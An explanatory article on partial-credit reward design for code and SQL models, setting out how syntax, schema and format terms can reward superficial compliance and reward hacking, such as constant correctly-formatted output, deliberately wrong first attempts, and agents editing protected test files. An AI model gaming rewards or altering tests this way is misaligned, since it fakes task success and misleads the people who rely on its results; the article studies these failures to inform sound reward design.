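# Partial-credit rewards for code-writing models, and how syntax and schema terms can reward superficial compliance

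## How code models are trained on the results of running their programs

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs from descriptions in ordinary language. It learns most of what it knows by predicting text, including large amounts of public source code. Developers then often train it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes programs, a computer runs them, and an automatic procedure turns the outcome into a number, called the reward, that guides the model's next adjustment. The outcome usually comes from unit tests, small checks that each pair an input with the correct output. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, call this a standard recipe for improving code models.

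On hard problems, nearly every program fails, so a reward given only for complete success leaves the model with nothing to learn from. Many designers therefore add partial credit for code that parses, runs or prints output of the right shape. However, a program can earn this credit without solving any part of the task.

Tests replaced an older way of judging generated code, which compared its text with a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) argued in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper on OpenAI's early code model Codex, that text comparison cannot account for the many different programs that do the same job. Their model's wrong programs often scored higher than its right ones on BLEU, a measure of overlapping word sequences.

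### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt that states a programming problem. The model being trained is called the policy because it is treated mathematically as a probability distribution over the programs it might write for that prompt. The model samples several programs from this distribution. Each program, with any reasoning that precedes it, is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group. *ExecVerify* (2026) reports groups of 8, while Li and colleagues used groups of 16. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs had 768 updates with 64 problems per batch, so it used about 786,000 programs.

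Next, a script extracts the code from each reply and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that protects the rest of the machine. Chen and colleagues built theirs to stop generated programs from altering the host, reading sensitive data or sending data over the network. A time limit stops programs that would otherwise never finish.

The test results then become a reward. Suppose that problem $x$ has $K$ tests, and let $s_k(y)$ equal 1 if program $y$ passes test $k$ and 0 if it does not. The pass rate is

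$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_k(y).$$

The pass-rate reward is simply this fraction. The binary reward is stricter:

$$R_{\text{bin}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } r(x,y) = 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A program that passes 19 of 20 tests earns 0.95 if the reward is the fraction of tests passed, and zero if the reward is binary and requires passing them all. Both rewards depend on the quality of the tests. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) points out that even the binary reward is reliable only when the test suite is complete and its expected outputs are trustworthy.

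Researchers usually measure the finished model by pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes every test. To estimate it for one problem, they sample $n$ programs, count the $c$ that pass everything, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If 2 programs out of 10 are correct, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is about 0.78. The gap can be large in practice. For example, Chen and colleagues solved 28.8% of their problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100. Pass@k gives no credit for partial success, regardless of how much the training reward gave.

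### From rewards to updates

The size of a reward means little on its own, so training compares it with the other rewards in the group. A rollout's advantage is how far its reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a method for training on mathematics problems, computes the advantage of rollout $i$ from the mean and standard deviation of its group's rewards:

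$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}.$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ under whatever rule the designer has chosen, and $N$ is the size of the group. Earlier methods used a second large model to predict the expected reward. The group average replaces this prediction and uses much less memory.

A close relative, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), compares each rollout with the average of the others and does not divide by anything:

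$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

*Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer et al., 2024) applied this older estimator to language models and found that it outperformed more complex methods at learning from human preferences.

If only one program in a group of eight passes every test, the binary rewards are one 1 and seven 0s, with a mean of 0.125 and a standard deviation of about 0.33. GRPO gives the correct program an advantage of about 2.65 and each of the others about −0.38. RLOO gives the correct program an advantage of 1 and each of the others about −0.14. Both methods push the policy towards the correct program.

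If all eight programs fail, every reward is 0 and so is the mean, which makes every advantage 0. (The standard deviation is also 0, and implementations add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing zero by zero.) RLOO gives the same result. Eight programs have been generated and tested, but the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call such groups degenerate in *Beyond Binary*. Eight perfect programs also form a degenerate group, but the model has less left to learn in that case. Some recipes add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which can move the weights a little even when all eight fail. Li and colleagues used no such penalty, so an all-failing group had no effect in their runs under the binary reward.

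Partial credit is meant to break these ties. If one of the eight failures earns 0.1 for some lesser achievement, the rewards differ again and the update has a direction, though whether that direction is useful depends on what earned the 0.1.

In its basic form, the training update multiplies each rollout's advantage by the gradient of the rollout's log-probability, which is the direction of change in the model's weights that most quickly makes the same text more likely. GRPO usually gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a rollout the same advantage. So if a program with the wrong algorithm gets a positive advantage because it parses correctly, the update reinforces the algorithm as well as the syntax.

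### The checks on the way to a correct program

A small example task is to read a line of whole numbers and print a JSON object whose only field, `largest`, holds the largest of them. JSON is a standard text format made of named fields. The four tests use the inputs `3 9 4`, `7`, `12 5 12` and `-5 -2`. Every program in the table below starts with the lines `import json` and `nums = [int(w) for w in input().split()]`, and only the last line varies.

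| Furthest check passed | Last line of the program | What happens | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (a reply in prose, with no code) | There is nothing to run | 0 |
| Answer can be extracted | `print(json.dumps({"largest": max(nums)})` | Syntax error: a bracket is missing | 0 |
| Code parses | `print(json.dumps({"largest": max(num)}))` | Crash: no variable has the name `num` | 0 |
| Code runs | `max(nums)` | It finds the answer and prints nothing | 0 |
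| Code prints output | `print("Largest:", max(nums))` | Right number, wrong form | 0 |
| Output has the right fields | `print(json.dumps({"largest": 0}))` | Same output for every input | 0 |
| Some tests pass | `print(json.dumps({"largest": max([0] + nums)}))` | Wrong when all the numbers are negative | 0.75 |
| All tests pass | `print(json.dumps({"largest": max(nums)}))` | Correct | 1 |

The silent program and the mislabelled one are based on failures that Sijwali and Saha (2026) saw repeatedly in competition-style problems in *SecureCodeRL*. A model can pass the early checks far more often than the last one. In their benchmark, 83.4% of DeepSeek-6.7B's programs were valid Python, but the model passed every test on only 14.3% of the problems.

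A binary reward gives the first seven rows of the table the same score, and a pass-rate reward does the same for the first six. A group containing only programs from those six rows would be degenerate under either reward. Credit for the intermediate checks would separate these programs, but it would not rank them by how close they are to a solution. The program that always prints zero ignores its input, yet it ranks four checks higher than the program with the missing bracket, which is one character away from correct. The checks are listed in the order a computer can make them, since code has to parse before it can run and run before it can print.

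### What designers pay for

A reward with added terms of this kind, meant to guide learning towards the goal, is called a shaped reward. It is dense if it often gives different scores to different failed attempts. The names of the terms are not fully standardized. A format term gives credit for putting the answer in the required tags or code block. For Sijwali and Saha, a syntax term gives credit for code that parses. In *Beyond Inference-Time Search*, Massoudi, Apaza and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write solvers for a selection puzzle, and they count code as syntactically valid only if it runs without an error or a timeout. The syntax-level reward in *ReEx-SQL* (2025), which concerns database queries, also requires the query to execute.

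"Schema" has two different meanings. In ordinary programs, it refers to the fields of the output. Massoudi and colleagues use a schema check that tests only whether the output contains a field named `selection`, whatever its value, and a separate check that tests for broken constraints. Credit for having the required fields is an output-schema term.

In database work a schema is the set of tables and columns in the database. There a schema-linking term gives credit for naming the same tables and columns as a reference query. *ReEx-SQL* computes it as an overlap:

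$$R_{\text{entity}} = \frac{|\text{names in the query} \cap \text{names in the reference}|}{|\text{names in the reference}|}.$$

Suppose the reference query lists customers who spent more than 100 euros, and the model's query lists those who spent less. Both name the same table and columns, so the model's query earns the full schema credit of 1 even though it returns the wrong customers. This kind of schema credit depends on the text of the query, unlike output-schema credit, which depends on what a program prints.

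A structure term gives credit outside the list of checks, for features of the code that the designer associates with good solutions. Massoudi and colleagues search the program for words such as "graph", "backtrack" and "precedence", and a single match earns the credit.

Any of these terms can be gated, meaning that it contributes to the reward only if a certain condition holds. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) uses a simple gate, giving credit for identifying the right tables and columns only if the finished query also returns the correct result.

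### Reward hacking and superficial compliance

Reward hacking is scoring highly on a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They distinguish the true reward, which captures what the designer wants, from a proxy, the imperfect substitute used in training. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines poor performance as doing worse on the true reward than a base policy chosen for comparison. If the base policy is the model before training, a code model that learns perfect formatting but solves the same number of problems as before has not hacked its reward in this sense.

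A single program shows superficial compliance when it passes a reward's checks without doing the task those checks are meant to test. For example, the program that prints `{"largest": 0}` whatever its input still parses, runs and prints output with the right field. Massoudi and colleagues designed their reward partly to move the policy out of what they call "syntax-only" optima, where the model writes valid Python that does nothing useful.

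Repeated updates can produce a policy that looks as if it set out to cheat, even if nothing like intent is involved. An untrained or half-trained model produces empty programs by chance, along with many other kinds of failure. Suppose seven rollouts crash and the eighth prints the constant zero in the right field, which earns a small bonus. The eighth then has the only positive advantage in its group, so the update makes it more likely. Under GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation can make that update as strong as the one a correct program would get. The formula that Ahmadian and colleagues use contains only rewards and probabilities, so the reason a program came out as it did doesn't affect the update.

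Designers have taken three approaches to rewarding the intermediate stages of a task. Sijwali and Saha reward every stage. They argue that when a model solves almost nothing, the reward needs to distinguish between its failures. The second approach rewards only results. In database work it is represented by *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* (2025), which favours a simple reward, while many others in the field combine execution feedback with credit for syntax, text overlap and schema conformance. The third approach rewards stages only if a set condition is met, as *TRUST-SQL* does with its schema credit. Massoudi and colleagues mix these approaches. They give small amounts of credit for running code and the right field even without a valid solution, but the largest term, for the quality of the solution, is zero if the program's answer breaks any constraint.

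## The case for paying for every stage of progress

Partial credit can help most when a model almost never succeeds. Before designing their reward, Sijwali and Saha tested three existing models on competition-style problems. The weakest, StarCoder2-7B, passed every test on only 1.3% of the problems. If it had the same chance on every problem, all eight programs in a group of eight would fail about 90% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups under a binary reward. The actual percentage would be higher because successes cluster on the easier problems.

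Failed programs also differ in ways that matter to a programmer. A program that computes the right answer but never prints it needs only a print statement, yet a binary reward gives it the same zero as gibberish. In *Reward Blindness*, Nair, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out the same problem with database queries. A query that joins the right tables but searches for "Female" where the database stores "F" earns nothing, the same as a query that is entirely wrong.

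Credit for the early stages also cannot put a failing program ahead of a correct one, because every correct program has to parse, run and print, and so gets that credit too. Progress on these stages can raise the success rate by itself. Only 20.2% of StarCoder2's programs were valid Python and 1.3% passed every test, so about 6.4% of the valid ones passed. If training made all its programs parse, and the newly valid ones were as good as the rest, the success rate would rise to 6.4% with no better algorithms. That is optimistic, since a model probably makes more syntax errors on problems it can't solve anyway. The argument for syntax credit also gets weaker as models improve. For DeepSeek-6.7B, the strongest of the three, the same calculation gives a rise from 14.3% to only 17.1%.

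### The first reward ladders

In *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (2022), the reward for completing Python programs came from compiler feedback. Le, Wang and colleagues brought in unit tests with *CodeRL*, also from 2022, and gave each program $y$ one of four rewards:

$$r(y) = \begin{cases} -1.0 & \text{if it does not compile,}\\ -0.6 & \text{if it crashes,}\\ -0.3 & \text{if it runs but fails any test,}\\ +1.0 & \text{if it passes every test.} \end{cases}$$

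A program gains only 0.3 by failing a test instead of crashing, but 1.3 by passing every test instead of failing one. A failing program can therefore get at most 35% of the way from the lowest reward to the highest. The number of failed tests makes no difference, so a program that passes 19 of 20 earns the same −0.3 as one that passes none.

Le and colleagues compared each sampled program with a baseline, the program the model writes when it always picks the most likely next token. If the baseline crashes and the sampled program runs but fails its tests, the difference in reward is +0.3, and the update makes the failing program more likely. They wanted this effect because it lets the model explore imperfect programs that are still better than its usual output.

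They also trained a smaller network, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and used its predictions to weight tokens differently in the update. They rejected the simpler option of scoring unfinished programs by their textual similarity to a reference solution, because such scores correlate poorly with correctness. Their models reached just over 2% pass@1 on APPS, a benchmark of 10,000 programming problems, and the argument for partial credit is strongest when pass rates are this low.

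Three later systems made the feedback more detailed. PPOCoder, the system in *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), combines compiler feedback with scores for how closely a program's syntax and meaning match a reference, and subtracts a penalty when the trained model drifts from the starting model. The matching scores can separate two programs that fail in the same way, but they also favour programs that resemble one particular solution.

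*RLTF* (2023) keeps feedback on the whole program and adds feedback on a limited span of its tokens. It weights the span feedback by the program's length divided by the span's length. Feedback on 20 tokens of a 200-token program therefore gets a weight of 10, which gives a short span as much influence on the update as a complete program.

*StepCoder* (2024) trains the model first to complete partly written programs and only later to write whole programs from the description. Completing a program is easier than writing a whole one, so the model can earn rewards for success early in training without any credit for failures. StepCoder also excludes unexecuted code from the update, since that code cannot have affected the test results.

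### A ladder for silent and mislabelled programs

Sijwali and Saha based the reward in *SecureCodeRL*, from January 2026, on the failures they saw in their benchmark. About 60% of failures were wrong output, 25% were no output, 8% were timeouts, 5% were crashes and 2% were memory errors. The list has no entry for syntax errors, although at least a sixth of each model's programs were invalid Python. If some of those were counted as "no output", missing print statements caused less than 25% of failures.

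Their reward has a functional part and a security part:

$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{func}} + 0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}.$$

The security score comes from Bandit, a tool that scans Python code for risky constructs, and it equals 1 when Bandit finds nothing. The functional score rises in steps and depends on $k$, the number of tests passed out of $T$.

| Furthest stage reached | Functional score | Total reward if Bandit finds nothing |
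|---|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 | 0.40 |
| Parses | 0.2 | 0.52 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 | 0.64 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 | 0.76 |
| Passes tests | $0.6 + 0.4 \cdot k/T$ | $0.76 + 0.24 \cdot k/T$ |

This reward gives failed programs much more credit than CodeRL's does. A program that prints a wrong answer gets 60% of the functional score, and even an empty file, which parses and runs, gets 40%. The reward separates a program that runs but prints nothing from one with a syntax error, as Sijwali and Saha intended. It is less useful for wrong output, the largest category, because a program whose only error is an unwanted label and a program with a hopeless algorithm both score 0.6 if neither passes a test.

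For the pilot, they fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, a small code model, on example solutions. They then trained three variants with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO. One variant, PPO-continue, resumed from the end of the PPO-simple run. They tested each model on 20 prompts. The last column below is the lowest mean reward that the ladder allows, given the reported syntax and test results and a perfect security score.

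| Model | Valid syntax | Passed at least one test | Reported mean reward | Lowest possible mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 45% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| PPO-simple | 15% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| PPO-fresh | 25% | 0% | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| PPO-continue | 60% | 5% | 0.41 | 0.48 |

Sijwali and Saha emphasise the rise in valid syntax from 45% to 60% and the one prompt on which PPO-continue passed a test. The rise is only three more programs out of 20, which could easily be chance. The other two PPO variants wrote valid code less often than the model they started from. PPO-continue had also trained for longer than PPO-simple, so its better result may not be due to the reward. Sijwali and Saha call the study a pilot and list a direct comparison of binary and partial-credit rewards as future work.

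All four reported rewards are also too low to fit the ladder. For example, nine of 20 programs are valid and each contributes at least 0.2 to the functional score, so the mean total should be at least 0.45, but the reported figure is 0.40. The four figures would fit a functional score equal to the plain pass rate if PPO-continue's one partial success passed between a sixth and a half of its tests. The evaluation may have used a different reward from the one described for training.

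The perfect security scores mean little because Bandit analyses a program's syntax tree, and code that does not parse has no syntax tree. With PPO-simple, 17 of the 20 programs do not parse. The earlier benchmark shows a similar pattern. StarCoder2 had a higher share of programs that counted as secure than DeepSeek-6.7B (99.7% against 96.3%), but a much lower share of valid programs (20.2% against 83.4%). In the pilot, every program scored 1 for security, so this term added 0.4 to every reward and could not favour any program over another.

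In June 2026, *Scheduled Partial-Credit RL for Reliable Code Generation with Small Language Models (WIP)* reported a larger test, in which Sijwali and Saha evaluated the same small model on 100 prompts. Trained with a binary reward first and then partial credit, the model reached 63% valid syntax and passed at least one test on 9% of prompts, with one attempt per prompt. Training with the binary reward alone left the model worse than it was after fine-tuning, which supports the researchers' original argument. However, training with partial credit from the start gave only 27% valid syntax.

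That last result doesn't fit well with the theory that partial credit helps because a weak model has nothing else to learn from. If that were the reason, partial credit should help most at the beginning, but the successful schedule introduced it late. The measure is also lenient, since passing one test falls far short of solving the problem.

### Six kinds of credit for a database query

The most detailed case for partial credit comes from text-to-SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question into a SQL database query. Pourreza, Talaei and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning-SQL* that checking only the query's result cannot distinguish a nearly correct query from a badly wrong one. Their reward is a weighted sum of six terms.

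| Term | Weight | What earns the credit |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | 3 | The query returns the same result as the reference query |
| Model judge | 2 | A second language model rates a failed query against the reference |
| Syntax | 1 | The query is valid and runs without an error |
| Schema linking | 1 | It names the same tables and columns as the reference |
| N-gram overlap | 1 | It contains the same pairs of adjacent tokens as the reference |
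| Format | 1 | The reasoning and the answer are in the required tags |

Both overlap terms use the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of items in either:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Superfluous columns lower this score. They cost nothing under the formula in *ReEx-SQL*, which divides by the reference's items alone.

Pourreza and colleagues chose the weights so that no wrong query can earn more than a correct one. In their pseudo-code, a correct query automatically gets full credit from the judge, so it earns at least 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 points even if it looks nothing like the reference. A wrong query can earn at most 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 6, and only with perfect marks on everything except the result. Without that automatic credit, a correct but unusual query could earn little more than 4 points and lose to a wrong query that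 closely copies the reference.

Even if correct queries always score higher than wrong ones, training can make a wrong query more likely, because it uses advantages rather than total rewards. Suppose a group of six contains a correct query that scores 9 points, a plausible wrong one that scores 5, and four bad ones that score 1 each. The mean is 3. The pseudo-code subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so the correct query gets an advantage of +6, but the plausible wrong one also gets +2 and becomes more likely.

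A correct query can also receive a negative advantage. If all six queries are correct, but five match the reference and earn 9 while the sixth is written differently and earns 7.5, the sixth gets an advantage of −1.25. An execution reward would score all six the same. The penalty comes from rewarding similarity to a reference, which a correct query doesn't need, unlike valid syntax.

Pourreza and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with GRPO on 8,026 questions from BIRD, a benchmark that covers 95 databases from 37 professional fields, according to the survey *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* by Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026). For the 7-billion-parameter model, they added the reward terms one at a time and measured how many of BIRD's development questions it answered correctly.

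| Reward used in training | Queries with valid syntax | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 93.02% | 58.73% |
| Execution only | 95.04% | 62.32% |
| + syntax | 96.41% | 62.84% |
| + schema linking | 95.76% | 63.10% |
| + n-gram overlap | 96.80% | 63.75% |
| Judge only | 95.56% | 63.75% |
| All terms | 96.21% | 64.01% |

Each added term improved the quality it measures, and accuracy rose at every step. The execution reward alone accounts for about two thirds of the total gain, though, and the other steps are small. On the 1,534-question development set, all the partial credit together added about 26 correct answers, including about eight from syntax credit. Pourreza and colleagues give one figure per reward, with no repeated runs to show how much the figures vary by chance.

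Credit from the judge alone worked as well as execution, syntax, schema and n-gram credit combined. The judge's rating reflects the query's meaning, so it may distinguish between failed queries more usefully than the simpler checks do. If the judge-only run gave full marks to correct queries, as the pseudo-code does, the rating also indirectly included the execution result.

This experiment provides little evidence about models that almost never succeed. The starting model already answered 58.73% of the questions correctly, and 93% of its queries were valid, so most groups would have contained a success without partial credit. Training with all six terms raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-parameter model by 13.5 points and that of the 14-billion-parameter model by only 2.2, which is consistent with weak models benefiting most from partial credit. But Pourreza and colleagues compared the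 full reward with execution alone only for the middle-sized model, so the pattern could instead reflect how much each model had left to learn.

*Think2SQL* (2025) makes a more direct comparison on a 3-billion-parameter model. A plain execution reward raised its accuracy from 38.2% to 48.5%, and a finer-grained reward that gives partial credit raised it to 50.0%. This advantage disappeared when the model had first learned from worked examples. Both rewards then gave 48.2%, and on the hardest questions the finer-grained one scored lower, at 30.5% against 34.3%.

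Nair and colleagues examined which kinds of error each reward can discourage by comparing the average reward for queries with and without a given error. For schema errors, they estimate that the difference is 0.35 under the execution-only reward that *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* favours and 0.48 under Reasoning-SQL's combined reward. For the other four kinds of error, the combined reward increases the difference by between 0.02 and 0.04. The estimates use published error counts from four systems that used no reinforcement learning, so they indicate where the extra terms might help but do not measure an effect of training.

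### Later work on the partial rewards

*Sparks of Tabular Reasoning via Text2SQL Reinforcement Learning* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell and Fauqueur, 2025) went further in the same direction by replacing the execution check with a count of textual changes. A language model counts the differences, $x$, between a query and the reference, and this term gives the query a reward of $1/(x+1)$, so a query with one wrong token still gets 0.5. Other terms are based on matching strings, matching clauses and a judge's rating from "Very Bad" to "Excellent".

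After this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on BIRD rose from 9.5% to 15.5%. OpenAI's o3-mini graded the queries in both training and evaluation, and the queries were not run in either. Some of the gain may therefore come from writing queries that o3-mini rates highly, whether or not they are correct. The Qwen model also improved by about 11 points on a separate test of questions about tables, which did not require writing SQL.

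Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) dispute a different part of the design in *Progress-SQL*, from June 2026. Reasoning-SQL scores one finished query, and they argue that this gives little guidance on how to correct a mistake. Their model gets up to four attempts at each training question. After a failed attempt, a program compares the query's structure with the reference and reports errors such as a missing join. The reward then depends partly on the improvement from the first attempt to the last:

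$$\Delta = F(\text{last query}) - F(\text{first query}).$$

Here $F$ is the average of a structural similarity score and the same overlap of adjacent tokens that Pourreza and colleagues use. Zhang and colleagues keep the overlap because a query with severe syntax errors has no structure to compare. An improvement earns $\Delta$ points, and a lack of improvement loses 0.25. Correct format earns 0.5 points, as does a query that runs at both the start and the end. A correct result earns 2 points on the first attempt, and this reward halves with each further attempt.

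Progress-SQL's 7-billion-parameter model answered 64.3% of BIRD's development questions correctly, against 64.0% for Reasoning-SQL, but the two figures are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues took a majority vote over eight queries, and their model scored 62.6% with a single query. Pourreza and colleagues first had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro remove irrelevant tables and columns from the database description. On Spider, another text-to-SQL benchmark, Progress-SQL has a clear lead of 87.1% to 78.7%.

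Removing one term at a time from the reward shows what each contributes. Accuracy on BIRD fell to 61.6% without the structural score, to 62.1% without the token overlap and to 63.1% without the credit for queries that run. The credit for queries that run added about a percentage point or less, as it did in Reasoning-SQL.

Accuracy dropped much more, to 47.5%, when Zhang and colleagues gave the full 2 points for a correct result on any attempt. This was below the untrained model's 52.3%, even though the reward kept rising during training. They explain that the model came to rely on the error reports, which it does not get in the final evaluation.

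Their formulas suggest an even stronger incentive, because without the deduction for late answers, a wrong first query can earn more than a correct one. A correct first query ends the exercise with no improvement, so it earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 − 0.25 = 2.75 points. If the first query runs but is wrong, and the second is correct and more similar to the reference, the model earns 0.5 + 0.5 + 2 + Δ, which is more than 3 because the improvement term Δ is positive. The deduction lowers this to 2 + Δ, which is more than 2.75 only if the first query was so poor that Δ exceeds 0.75.

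## The case for paying for correct results alone

The main argument for simpler rewards is that complicated ones can create unintended incentives, as Progress-SQL's reward did without its deduction for late answers. Training pushes up each added term whether or not the programs improve, and the designer has to balance the term's weight against the others.

A simple reward is also easier to check. Under a binary reward, the average reward is the share of programs that pass every test, so if the tests are sound, a rising average means the model is solving more problems. A reward that adds several terms can rise for other reasons, as it did in the Progress-SQL run without the deduction.

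An added reward term can lower accuracy even if it measures something relevant. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems. Their main added term estimates how much each part of a solution changes the chance of a correct answer. With a small weight on this term, the results were within 3 percentage points of those from rewarding only the final answer. With a large weight, accuracy was 12.4 points lower, although the term still pushed the model in nearly the same direction as an independent estimate of how to improve accuracy. They think the model may have over-optimised the term.

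Estimating those chances for the term also took 91% of all the text the model generated. For the same amount of text, training made 584 updates without the term and only 50 with it, and accuracy was 14.3 points lower with it. Syntax credit doesn't have this problem, since parsing a program takes almost no compute.

### The reward in Arctic-Text2SQL-R1

Researchers at the data company Snowflake and two universities made the case for a simple reward in database work in May 2025. Their reward in *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* has three values:

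$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the query's result matches the reference result,}\\ 0.1 & \text{if the query runs but its result is wrong,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

They rejected credit for text overlap and for matching the reference's schema because they expected such terms to encourage reward hacking and brittle behaviour. Their evidence is thin. They write that reward hacking has appeared in models that translate language into formal queries, but they cite a theoretical 2022 paper by Skalse and colleagues that contains no such experiments. They also tried several other reward designs, but none brought a significant improvement. The more detailed ones led to what they call "lazy" behaviour, where the model settled for easy short-term rewards instead of correct answers. They give no figures for this and don't describe the designs.

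The paper's abstract describes the reward as based solely on execution correctness, but the 0.1 is a syntax term because it rewards code that runs. In later work, Nair and colleagues overlook this term, calling the reward execution-only and giving a formula that assigns 1 to a matching result and 0 to anything else.

The small bonus for queries that run can have a large effect. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* used groups of 16 queries. If 15 of them crash and one runs but returns the wrong rows, GRPO gives that one an advantage of about 3.87. A single correct query among 15 crashes would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards removes the difference in scale.

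Because the bonus is small, it can make wrong queries more likely only in groups with one correct query or none. Two correct queries out of 16 bring the group's average reward to at least 0.125, which is more than any wrong query can earn. More generally, if a correct program earns 1 and a wrong one earns at most $b$, no wrong program can have a positive advantage once the share of correct programs in the group reaches $b$.

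### What the benchmark results show about the reward

The largest Arctic model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 71.8% on BIRD's test set, which put it first among single models on the leaderboard in May 2025. It averaged 59.5% over six text-to-SQL benchmarks, against 55.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Much of this success came from choices other than the reward. On BIRD's development questions, an early 32-billion-parameter version scored 64.9%. Online training raised this to 66.6%, a starting model with more SQL training raised it to 67.9%, and a better prompt raised it to 70.5%.

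The researchers also compared their method with three systems that use more complex rewards. One of them, SQL-R1, adds terms for length, syntax and format to the execution result.

 The table gives each system's accuracy on BIRD's development questions and on Spider, with the Arctic result first.

| Compared with | Starting model | BIRD | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5% vs 64.2% | 87.2% vs 81.4% |
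| Think2SQL | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 63.9% vs 56.1% | 85.0% vs 82.4% |
| SQL-R1 (majority vote) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 64.8% vs 63.1% | 87.1% vs 86.1% |
| SQL-R1 (majority vote) | OmniSQL-7B | 69.4% vs 66.6% | 88.6% vs 88.7% |

The simple reward is ahead in seven of the eight comparisons, but the systems differ in more than their rewards. For example, the Arctic researchers dropped training questions whose reference query returns nothing, while Pourreza and colleagues filtered theirs with large language models. The Spider figures suggest that prompts or evaluation methods also differed. *Arctic-Text2SQL-R1* lists 86.6% for the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, while the same model scored only 81.4% after Reasoning-SQL's training. The Arctic training raised the score by only 0.6 points, to 87.2%, so the reward probably explains little of the gap between the two trained models.

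In an experiment by Pourreza and colleagues that changed only the reward, the model scored 1.7 points higher with the added terms. The Arctic results show that a model can reach the top of a leaderboard without credit for schema or text overlap, but not that such credit would have made it worse.

### DeepSeek-R1 and more recent recipes

The Arctic researchers compare their design to earlier rewards for mathematics and logic, including the one in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with two rule-based terms of equal weight. One is for accuracy, which is checked on programming problems by running the code against tests, and the other is for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The paper's introduction describes the reward as based solely on correct answers, which is again a simplification. If both terms range from 0 to 1, a wrong answer in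 the right format earns half of the maximum.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models (networks trained to score answers) because it had found them open to reward hacking in large-scale training. This argument is weaker against syntax credit, because a neural scorer can misjudge the quality it is supposed to measure, whereas a parser is right about whether code parses. The problem with syntax credit is only that code can parse and still be far from solving the task. A closer parallel is the term DeepSeek added in a later stage of training to keep the reasoning in one language, which made the text more readable but slightly lowered performance.

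Recent recipes for training code models use different rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. *Li$^{2}$SAO* (2026) does the same for agents that repair software, and it restores protected test files before scoring so that an agent's edits to them have no effect. *RefineRL* (2026) calls the pass-or-fail reward standard but uses the square of the fraction of tests passed before the first failure, so a program that fails halfway through the list receives 0.25.

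Two other recipes give partial credit. For programs in the language Q, *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bonus of 2 to the pass rate when every test passes. With five tests, four passes earn 0.8 and five earn 3. *Let Execution Do the Teaching* (2026), a recipe for C++, gives credit for passed tests and for other checks, including compilation and source code structure. Most of this partial credit is for passing tests, and Li and colleagues found that replacing a binary reward with the pass rate made little difference to the final model.

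Recipes with a binary reward need another way to avoid degenerate groups. *Nemotron-Cascade* removed problems that a strong model, DeepSeek-R1-0528, failed in all eight attempts and those that a smaller model always solved. This left 9,800 problems, but the model never trains on the hardest ones. Singh and colleagues found some support for choosing problems carefully. Training on problems that the model was predicted to solve about half the time raised accuracy by 1.7 points for one small model and 0.8 for another, with the same amount of generated text. Doubling the initial learning rate raised accuracy by nearly as much.

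### The potential-based shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) made the theoretical argument against arbitrary bonuses in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. They asked which additions to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. They described a task as a series of states, with an action leading from each state to the next. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token.

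A potential function $\Phi$ assigns a number to every state. The shaping term for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, or equals 1 if they count in full. If the added reward has this form, any policy that is optimal with it is also optimal without it, and vice versa. Additions of any other form can change which policy is best, unless the designer knows something more about the task.

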